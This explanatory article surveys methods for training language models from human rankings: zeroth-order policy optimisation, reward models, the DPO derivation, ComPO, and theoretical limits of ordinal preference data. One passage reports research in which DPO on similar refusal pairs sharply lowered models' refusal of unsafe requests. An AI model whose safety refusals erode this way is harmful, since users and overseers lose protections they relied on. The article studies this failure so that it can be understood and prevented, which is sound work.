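ZPG reached an average total reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO and 1.71 for an online version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. Ordinary DPO scored −4.13. ZPG's lead over the reward model is small, with a reported margin of 0.09 on each figure, and the reward model had learned from half as many human answers. DPO's failure is weak evidence about chatbots because its formula assumes that an action always has the same result, which is false on this grid but true when a language model adds a word to its text.

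In a related test, cutting the panel from 1,000 to 100 hardly changed ZPG's final score, which went from 2.13 to 2.02, but performance fluctuated more during training. A figure caption gives the smaller panel as 200. Even with 100 panellists, the run used 100 million answers, which would take about 56 working years at four seconds each. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that their algorithms need many live human queries, both in theory and in experiments, and that this "may limit their practicality". They suggest reusing answers from earlier rounds or replacing people with AI raters.

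*Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, April 2026) describes a version that divides the work among many devices. Each device alters only its own block of parameters, by plus or minus a fixed amount. A local panel compares batches of trajectories from the altered and current policies. The device then sends one bit, the panel's majority verdict, and the shared model moves each block in the direction its panel preferred.

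This algorithm uses only the direction of the vote, so it needs no formula for turning vote shares into rewards and is closer to a pure ranking method than ZPG. On four simulated-robot tasks, it outperformed a more standard way of combining updates. Its bound on the total number of trajectories people must evaluate is the same for one device or many, so dividing the work shortens the wait without reducing the human labour.

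Wang and colleagues also define the smallest difference in value that a panel can reliably recognise from batches of a given size. Larger batches make the verdict more accurate but leave fewer rounds for the same budget. They also make it harder for the rater to judge which of two batches is better on average.

### Searching a few settings instead of all the weights

A more practical way to save human time is to choose a small search space from the start. Fitting spectacles or a hearing aid works this way, since a few numbers describe the whole adjustment. For a language model, the search might cover the randomness of its word choice, the typical length of its answers, or the instruction that precedes every conversation.

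Teams can also train only a small part of the network. Qiu and colleagues mention two earlier projects, one that tuned 325 parameters in a model's last layer and one that tuned up to 1,600 in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. By the crude rule of 100 rankings per parameter, the first would take 32,500 rankings and the second up to 160,000, or about 150 and 760 hours at 17 seconds each. These estimates don't require guessing the intrinsic dimension, because the team chooses how many parameters to train.

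Choosing between written instructions needs no gradient at all. Suppose a team has 20 candidate instructions and runs a knockout tournament, with 19 matches. In each match, raters compare responses to 65 different user requests, and the instruction that wins more of them goes through. If the best instruction wins 60% of comparisons against any rival, it survives each match about 95% of the time. It has to win four or five matches, so it wins the tournament roughly 80% of the time. The total is

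19 × 65 = 1,235 comparisons.

If a rater needs two minutes to read each pair, the ranking takes 41 hours. Several raters could finish within a week, and the result would apply to every later conversation.

Better algorithms choose which comparisons to ask people for. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), the learner selects a context and two options each round, such as two prompts, whose comparison should improve its choices most. It then updates its estimate of the latent objective, assuming that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Preferential Bayesian optimisation, a related approach and the subject of *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025), keeps a running estimate of the objective and of its uncertainty at every setting. It can therefore reuse each answer to predict how people would judge settings they haven't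 seen, whereas ZO-RankSGD and ZPG in their basic forms use each answer for one step and then discard it.

A small search space limits what the search can achieve. A new instruction can bring out behaviour the model is already capable of, such as asking a question before giving advice, but it can't reliably add knowledge or skills the model lacks. The team also decides in advance which settings to vary, so if users are unhappy about something none of those settings affects, the team will only learn from their rankings which option is least bad.

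## Training from stored comparisons: reward models, DPO and ComPO

Most teams collect comparisons first and train on them afterwards, so people don't have to rank responses during training. The number of comparisons people make is then fixed, however many updates the algorithm makes. To reuse the same comparisons for many updates, the training method has to infer what no rater stated, such as how much better one response is than another and how people would judge a response they never saw.

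### Fitting a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model after it has learned to imitate example answers. Developers then usually add one layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The copy already represents a lot about the meaning of text, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which qualities raters like.

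For a prompt with K ranked responses, the training loss is

loss = −(1/number of pairs) × the sum over all pairs of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Ranking K responses to a prompt gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the loss divides by this number. Lambert explains that without the division, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Training on each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push is σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response being preferred. This is 0.73 if the chosen response scores 1 point lower, 0.27 if it scores 1 point higher and 0.02 if it scores 4 points higher. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

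The loss also sets the gap between two responses' scores according to how the raters split. For a single pair, the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)), as in ZPG's formula, where p is the share of raters who prefer the first response. This gap is infinite when all the raters agree, but a reward model's scores don't usually grow without limit, because the same weights also have to fit thousands of other pairs.

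Since only differences between scores matter, Ouyang and colleagues could shift the InstructGPT scores so that the raters' own example answers averaged 0.

Once trained, the reward model can score any response to any prompt, as often as needed. A team can average these scores over thousands of prompts, which it couldn't do with separate orderings. The simplest use is to generate many responses, score them all and return the best. This needs no further training of the policy, but it multiplies the compute needed for every answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the gains for a dialogue model levelled off at about 128 responses per prompt.

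A stored comparison about one prompt affects the scores for other prompts only because the network gives similar scores to texts that it represents in similar ways. *SuperHF* (2023) cites earlier findings that training a reward model makes better use of a dataset than training the policy to imitate the preferred responses, because the reward model extends the raters' preferences to a wider range of text.

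The extension becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those that people compared, which is why reinforcement learning needs the KL penalty. Applied to a single response, the penalty gives

adjusted score = r(response) − β log(π(response)/π_ref(response)).

Here π is the response's probability under the policy, and π_ref is its probability under the starting model, usually called the reference model. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.46 points. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

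### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same goal, a high reward with a KL penalty, but removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in four steps. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's responses y, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

**Find the best policy.** Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

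where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose three responses have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 and rescales them to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, they become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. A smaller β lets the policy move further towards the response with the highest reward.

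**Solve for the reward.** Rearranging the formula gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

This can't be used directly, because for a language model Z is a sum over every text it could write.

**Compare two responses.** The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt and have the same Z, so β log Z cancels:

P(A over B) = σ(β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B))).

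In the example with β = 1, the third response rose from 0.20 to 0.53 and the first fell from 0.50 to 0.18. The two logarithms are about 0.97 and −1.03. They differ by 2, the original gap in reward.

**Train the policy.** Replacing π* with the policy in training and using the reward model's loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

The policy now serves as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that response's probability. Z also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, so a version of the loss can use whole rankings without splitting them into pairs.

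Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution does not rule out any possible preferences. Any reward function can be written in this form, apart from a constant for each prompt that does not change the predicted choices or the best policy.

DPO uses the same noise model as a reward model but limits the policy's drift from the reference model less directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Reinforcement learning measures drift on the policy's current responses, while the DPO loss is computed only on stored ones.

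The limit also depends on how much raters disagree. If 73% prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 1. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's must then grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In a long response, small changes to each word's probability can produce a factor this large, because the response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If the dataset holds only one vote on the pair, the loss keeps falling however large the ratio becomes, so only the other pairs and the end of training limit how far the policy moves.

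DPO did well in the original tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged its summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO with a learned reward model. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. DPO can therefore generalise to new prompts without a separate reward model, at least from one summarising task to another.

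Part of DPO's advantage may come from easier optimisation. In a test on film reviews, where a program supplied the true reward, DPO did better than PPO even when PPO used that reward. An inaccurate reward model therefore can't explain PPO's weaker result in that test.

### Why a preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on how probable the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall even when both become less probable. Suppose the chosen response drops from a probability of 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.01. The chosen response is now 20 times as probable as the rejected one, which counts as a large improvement under the loss. But the other 0.59 of probability that the two responses had must go to responses that no rater compared.

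Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They studied it using one-word answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on one prompt.

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 and "Yes" again gained. These figures show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went mainly to other forms of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

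This happens because of how a language model chooses words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and it has another list for every word it can produce. A word's score is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries), and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's list in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

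An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this can favour "Yes". Let the first number represent agreement and the second emphasis:

| Word | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| No | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), and adding this to the text's list changes the scores as shown. The score for "No" has risen relative to the score for "Never", which was the aim of the training. But "Never" expresses more disagreement than "No", so moving the text's list away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement.

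Similar pairs are prone to this because subtraction removes most of what the two answers share. Here they share the disagreement, which the developer wanted to keep. The remaining difference can point towards something unrelated to the preferred answer, or even opposite to it.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal lists at every position in each response. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the totals for the preferred and rejected responses, their similarity score, called CHES, is

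CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses fell in probability, though at low scores they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect, so two responses can look different to a reader and still be similar as measured by CHES.

In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They generated two responses to each request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so one good answer was ranked below another. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT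 from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and made the models refuse more often. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may usually do little harm in that setting. The risk is greater when most alternatives to the preferred answer are bad, as with unsafe requests.

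This gives dataset builders another reason to collect varied responses.

### ComPO's oracle and its convergence guarantee

Peter Chen, Xi Chen, Wotao Yin and Tianyi Lin developed a method that learns from similar pairs instead of discarding them. They presented it in *ComPO* at NeurIPS 2025 and extended it in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* in September 2026.

ComPO's oracle counts new weights as better only if they make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, either for a stored pair or on average over a small batch. If both likelihoods fall, the new weights fail this test even when the gap between them has grown, a change that would lower DPO's loss.

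The basic algorithm turns these answers into an update using the one-bit gradient estimator of Cai and colleagues. Each round has four steps.

1. Draw m random directions z₁, …, zₘ, each of length 1.
2. Move the weights a small distance r along each direction. Record yᵢ = −1 if the oracle counts the result as better and +1 otherwise.
3. Find the direction g that makes the sum of yᵢ(zᵢ · g) as large as possible, subject to two limits: the length of g is at most 1, and its entries, ignoring signs, add up to at most √s.
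4. Move the weights a fixed step against g.

The limit of √s expresses the assumption that the gradient of the latent objective f is sparse, meaning that a few weights account for most of the slope. Formally, the absolute values of the gradient's entries must add up to at most √s times its length. For example, the gradient (3, 4, 0, 0) has a sum of 7 and a length of 5. Its two non-zero entries suggest s = 2, and the condition holds because 7 is less than √2 × 5, or about 7.07.

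Sparsity is what allows the method to avoid a query count that grows in proportion to the number of parameters. To reach a point where the gradient is shorter than ε, with a probability of failure of at most Λ, the theorem requires

- T = 10ℓΔ/ε² rounds, rounded up
- m = c × [s log(2d/s) + log(2T/Λ)] comparisons per round.

Here d is the number of weights, ℓ limits how fast the slope can change, Δ is the most that f can fall from its starting value, and c is an unspecified constant. With s = 1,000, the term s log(2d/s) is about 9,500 for 7 million weights and 16,500 for 7 billion. Multiplying the number of weights by a thousand therefore increases this term by only about 70%.

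The theorem also requires an f that matches the oracle exactly. The value of f must be lower for one setting than another whenever the oracle counts the first as better, and only then. Three possible settings of the weights show why this is a problem:

| Weights | Log-likelihood of preferred response | Log-likelihood of rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | −50 |
| B | −49 | −51 |
| C | −48 | −49 |

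B is better than A by the oracle's test, so f must be lower at B. Both responses are more likely under C than under A, so neither A nor C counts as better and f must be equal at A and C. For the same reason, f must be equal at B and C. Then f is equal at A and B, which contradicts the first result. No function can match the oracle if the model can reach three such settings, and a model with billions of weights can easily raise two likelihoods together.

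The experiments also point to a mismatch. If a smooth f matched the oracle, about half of all very small random changes would lower f. For the first ten similar pairs that Chen and colleagues examined on Mistral-7B-Base, the average number of changes that passed the test ranged from 242 to 591, which is 15% to 37% of their standard 1,600 changes per round.

The method can still make progress without the theorem. Subtracting the sum of yᵢzᵢ moves the weights, on average, towards the changes that passed the test, which is a sensible way to raise one likelihood and lower the other. But a computer can calculate the gradient of each likelihood, so a team could look for changes that do this without random trials.

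Chen and colleagues say that one practical advantage of random trials is lower memory use. For Llama-3-8B, ComPO needed about 23 GB on each graphics processor, compared with a reported 77 GB for DPO. They caution that these figures come from different hardware. ComPO also spread its work over 30 processors.

### The version that trained real models

The practical algorithm takes several shortcuts. It changes only the output layer, which has about 130 million weights in Mistral-7B. It adds up yᵢzᵢ, scales the result to length 1 and sets small entries to zero, instead of solving for the best sparse direction. The step size is proportional to the share of changes that passed the test, and the algorithm skips the update if that share is 20% or less.

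Chen and colleagues first use the reference model to divide the stored pairs into "clean" and "noisy" ones. A pair is noisy if the log-likelihoods of its two responses differ by at most 3, so one is at most about 20 times as probable as the other. A noisy pair's label may still be correct. They run DPO on the clean pairs, then run ComPO for 100 iterations on the first 100 noisy pairs.

This split measures similarity only roughly, since a refusal and a harmful answer can be equally probable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CHES may separate the pairs better, but their measure takes less computation. Leaving out the noisy pairs did not consistently improve DPO.

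Each iteration tries 1,600 changes for the Mistral models and 1,800 for the Llama and Gemma-2 models, so a run makes 160,000 to 180,000 comparisons. On 30 processors, 600 changes to Mistral-7B took 50 seconds. At that rate, a full Mistral-7B run takes less than four hours.

These numbers are far from the theorem's requirements. The threshold for small entries kept 1.18% of the output layer in Mistral-7B, or about 1.5 million weights. If s were 1.5 million, s log(2d/s) would be about 7.7 million, compared with the 1,600 changes tried. The low share of surviving entries isn't evidence of sparsity either, because a vector of random noise with 130 million entries, scaled to length 1, would keep about 1.2% at the same threshold.

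In *ComPO*, Chen and colleagues checked that the updates can move likelihoods as intended. For one pair on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a training run made the preferred response about 3% more likely and the rejected one about 10% less likely. They got similar but smaller effects on Gemma-2-9B and describe the results for Mistral-7B as mixed.

### Test scores

The main benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's responses with its own responses. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. The 2025 paper's main table shows the best of five ComPO runs, and the averages are in an appendix.

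| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on clean pairs, then ComPO: best run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71% | 11.66% | 11.04% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14% | 26.17% | 25.02% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14% | 5.39% | 4.66% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59% | 35.79% | 34.15% |

ComPO beats DPO by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points with the best runs and by 0.5 to 1.6 with the averages. The averages are the fairer comparison, because choosing the best of several runs favours ComPO. On average, ComPO still improves on DPO for all four models, but for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base the improvement is no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

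ComPO also improved models already trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. On three models, the length-controlled win rate rose by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Trying more changes per iteration helped, with diminishing returns: going from 800 to 5,400 on Mistral-7B-Instruct increased the average win rate from 24.72% to 26.49%.

The 2026 extension also checks how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The policy generates unlabelled responses to new prompts, and the algorithm measures how much more likely those responses are under the current weights than under the reference model. If this drift passes a threshold, the algorithm takes smaller steps. It can also replay batches of pairs that recently produced an update.

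| Starting model | DPO | DPO, then ComPO | With drift check | With drift check and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.28% | 16.20% | 17.43% | 18.57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.72% | 12.35% | 12.70% | 13.05% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.30% | 40.00% | 42.07% | 42.55% |

These are also length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but with GPT-4.1 settings, so they aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Chen and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a stricter version that rejects any update beyond a fixed KL limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested, which measures drift per word and only reduces the step size.

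### How far ComPO connects the theory to human preferences

ComPO's oracle uses stored labels, so the 160,000 comparisons in a Mistral run contain no more information about anyone's preferences than the labels on the 100 pairs they come from. Extra comparisons help the algorithm find a direction that fits those labels, but they can't correct a wrong label.

Language models, rather than people, directly supplied the preference labels, as well as judging the results on the main benchmarks. The labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset built with feedback described in its paper's title as "scaled AI feedback".

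Which method scores better can depend on the judge. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 14.4% after DPO, compared with 10.5% in ComPO's best run and 9.9% on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured longer answers, and that this affected the results because Arena-Hard's win rates weren't adjusted for length. The average response length was 513 for DPO and 468 for ComPO, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove length was the cause.

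When GPT-4.1 judged the same benchmark, DPO scored 10.4% and ComPO averaged 10.8%. ComPO had clearly lost under the previous judge but now led slightly, with the same training method and starting model. Finding out which judge is closer to what users want would require human comparisons of the two models' answers.

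## Whether order alone can identify the best model

People who compared two models' answers to every prompt and never made a mistake could still end up choosing the worse model.

Order alone would identify the best model if raters ranked whole models by overall value. Models with values of 3, 5 and 9 stay in the same order if we square the values or take their logarithms, so we could pick the best one without knowing the exact values. In preference data, however, raters rank responses to one prompt at a time. A model's overall value is a sum over prompts, and calculating that sum requires knowing how valuable each response is, not only how the responses rank.

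In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, and avoiding it is worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. The last column of the table adds a case in which the medical question is trivial.

| Prompt | Better model | Size of the difference | Size if the medical question is trivial |
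|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| First style improvement | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second style improvement | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overall | | A is ahead by 99.6 | B is ahead by 0.1 |

A rater gives the same three answers in both cases, preferring B on two prompts out of three. Counting wins would therefore select B both times, which is a serious mistake in the first case. Asking the rater to rank the two models as wholes would avoid the problem, but Whitfill and Slocum note that a rater might need weeks to decide which of two real chatbots they prefer.

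### Why more comparisons don't help

Whitfill and Slocum turn the example into a theorem. They consider only one person's preferences, the developer's, so disagreement between people plays no part. They also assume that these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory, which together imply that a policy's value has the form

value of π = the sum over prompts x and responses y of π(y given x) × r(x, y).

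The reward r(x, y) includes how much the prompt x matters. Doubling the rewards on every prompt doesn't change which model is best, but doubling them on only one prompt can.

According to the theorem, no algorithm can find the most preferred model in every case if its data show only which response is better, however many pairs there are. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

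Whether order alone can identify the best model depends on whether improving the responses to some prompts means worsening others. If some available model gave the best response to every prompt, order would be enough to identify it. In practice, one set of weights has to serve all the prompts, and the KL penalty limits how far training can change the model. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer, but training clearly worsened the model's fit to some pairs while improving it on others.

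A theorem can show that rankings may fail to identify the better model, but not how often this happens. To measure that, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to judge each model as a whole. Raters compared the responses to each prompt and stated how much they would pay for the better one. The DPO algorithm used only which response won, while the algorithm the paper calls CDPO used the amounts. In 401 trials, DPO favoured the rater's preferred model 83% of the time, and CDPO did so 90% of the time.

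Order alone was therefore usually enough in this test. The two algorithms disagreed in 48 trials, about one in eight. CDPO's choice counted as correct in 44 of these and DPO's in 16, so both must have counted as correct in 12, presumably because the rater had no preference. The raters had already put prices on the individual differences, which may have encouraged them to judge the models by adding up those prices.

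Even for a single decision, the best choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another if the result is uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a choice between a safe action, which always earns 0, and a risky one, which has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is more than 10 and worse if it is less. But someone ranking the outcomes will put the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last in either case. Asking the person to choose between the safe action and the gamble itself would show which is better, because that compares two whole policies.

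### How much a ranking method can lose

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) measures the possible loss. The paper represents a language model as a fixed set of S strategies learned before post-training, such as answering directly or checking each step. In this account, post-training only teaches the model which strategy to use for which query. The model can't tell all queries apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.

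Their introductory example has three queries that the model cannot distinguish. It must choose one strategy for all three. These utilities fit their description:

| Query | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

Strategy C is the best choice overall, yet it never comes first on any query. Zhao and colleagues call it a "compromise candidate", comparing the queries to voters in an election. They cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called Borda count. With three candidates, this rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so A wins with 4 points, ahead of C with 3 and B with 2.

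Counting the rankings differently can't solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, every ranking would stay the same, but A would be the best choice.

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Even if an algorithm can request unlimited perfect comparisons of any pair of strategies on any query, its distortion is at least of order √S, provided there are far more queries than strategies or internal representations.

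A case with 100 strategies shows how the proof works.

1. Divide the queries into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Group 1 ranks strategy 1 first, group 2 ranks strategy 2 first, and so on.
2. The algorithm has to choose a policy from these rankings alone. Whatever it chooses, at least one of the ten favourite strategies has a probability of no more than 1/10. Suppose this is strategy 7.
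3. Now suppose that group 7 gets a utility of 1 from strategy 7 and almost nothing from the others, while every other group gets about 0.01 from any strategy. Tiny differences keep all the rankings as they were.

Always using strategy 7 would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. A policy that spreads its choices evenly over the ten favourites earns 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the best policy is 5.7 times as good. The rankings could not have shown that group 7 was the one with something at stake.

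In this construction, the utilities for each query add up to 1. If that total can vary between queries, the possible loss rises from order √S to order S.

These are worst cases, because the proof sets the utilities after the algorithm's policy is fixed, whereas real users don't choose their needs to defeat a training method. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility in the example wouldn't change how much better one choice is than another, but it would reduce the ratio from 5.7 to 1.09. The theorem is more useful as proof that unlimited comparisons don't remove the problem than as an estimate of how much a particular chatbot loses.

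Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, where a model goes back to check or correct its reasoning, is a compromise candidate in practice. It helps when the model has made a mistake and otherwise only makes the answer longer. In the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model trained on problems with checkable answers, they found that the vast majority of backtracking served no purpose. Since the model can't predict when it will need to backtrack, backtracking often may still work best.

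To see whether preference data would discourage this, they took 50 reasoning and mathematics questions and selected two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They then asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to pick the better answer. It preferred the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both with InstructGPT's labelling instructions and with a very short prompt.

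No people took part, so the experiment shows how one model judges such answers. Both answers in every pair were correct, so it left out questions where backtracking is needed to reach the correct answer. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable, but the harm comes from giving that small preference the same weight as a comparison in which backtracking corrected the answer. If backtracking corrects one answer in ten and makes the other nine slightly tedious, it loses nine comparisons out of ten.

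### Whether mistakes reveal the strength of a preference

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes that raters always pick the better response. Real raters are inconsistent, and defenders of RLHF can reply that how often they disagree shows how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a style improvement worth 0.2 wins 55% of comparisons and a medical correction worth 100 wins practically all of them. With enough votes on each pair, ZPG's formula, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of votes a response wins, gives differences in value that can be added up across prompts.

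*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. If raters compare fragments of behaviour and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their choice probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur. These raters are more informative than raters who never make mistakes, whose choices reveal only an order. The paper also warns that many other patterns of mistakes don't have this property.

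In practice, datasets rarely have enough votes on each pair to estimate the gap between the two responses. Whitfill and Slocum point out that datasets typically contain a single comparison of each pair, which doesn't give a share of votes to convert into a gap. Even ten votes give only a rough estimate: a split of 8 to 2 suggests a gap of about 1.4 but is compatible with anything from about 0 to 3. Pooling the votes on similar pairs, as a reward model does, helps only if the gaps in those pairs are similar.

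Very large gaps are even harder to measure. With a gap of 10, Bradley–Terry predicts one dissenting vote in about 22,000. Until one appears, nobody can distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100.

The share of votes may also fail to reflect how important an error is. A response with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice could each lose nearly 100% of comparisons with a corrected version, and Bradley–Terry would then treat the two corrections as equally valuable. More votes would only confirm that both choices are nearly unanimous.

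The opposite mistake is possible too. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one response over another is

log-odds = η + β × (difference in value after careful thought).

The factor β measures how much attention the rater gives to what matters in that comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first or longer response. A difference of 4 with β = 0.05 and a difference of 0.2 with β = 1 both give log-odds of 0.2 and a 55% share. The votes look the same, although Xing calls the first comparison "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close". A comparison is hard because hidden when, for example, most raters fail to notice that an answer is subtly misleading.

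If raters pay more attention to some pairs than others, a reward model can get the order wrong even when most raters prefer the better response in every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, where A is the best and C the worst. In one version, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%. When raters compare all the pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores follow the average win rates, so the reward model puts B first, however many votes it has.

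Zhao and colleagues object that developers would have to know the link between noise and strength in advance, and generally have no way to verify it. They consider another version of Bradley–Terry, in which the chance of choosing A over B is

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give the better response 75% of the votes, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.003. We can infer from the votes the ratio between two utilities, but not whether the query is important. This is why Zhao and colleagues' loss of order S applies even to data with this kind of noise.

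Under the usual rule, each log-odds value is a difference between two scores, so the values around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must add up to zero. A team with repeated votes can at least check this. In Xing's example the values add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores can fit them. Xing applied this idea to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found more circularity than sampling noise could explain.

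That is evidence against a single Bradley–Terry score, but it doesn't show that limited attention is the cause, because pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce loops. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the scores measure value. If everyone likes a familiar format to the same degree, the sums still come to zero, and each response's score partly reflects its format.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts people would pay for better responses don't follow the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the formula specifies the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, not how gap sizes are distributed across thousands of pairs.

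### When each ranking reflects a different situation

Even with the right noise model, the votes reveal a gap only if people judge roughly the same gap many times. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, study what happens when that gap keeps changing. In each round, a learner chooses from a fixed set of options, such as several chatbots that could answer a user, and then sees a ranking of options. The ranking may reflect how useful each option was in that round, as when a new customer ranks the options and leaves. It may instead reflect each option's average usefulness so far, as when a regular customer remembers past rounds.

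Ranking by average usefulness is close to ranking whole policies, while ranking the current round is like comparing responses to one prompt.

Liu and colleagues measure success by regret, the total utility of the best single option minus the total utility the learner obtained. Learning succeeds if the average regret per round shrinks to zero. They assume Plackett–Luce noise with a temperature τ. At a low temperature, the better option almost always ranks first.

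| What the ranking reflects | When learning is possible | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Utility in the current round | The total change in utilities over T rounds grows more slowly than T | Utilities can change arbitrarily fast |
| Average utility of all the options | The noise stays at a fixed level, however fast utilities change | The rankings have almost no noise |
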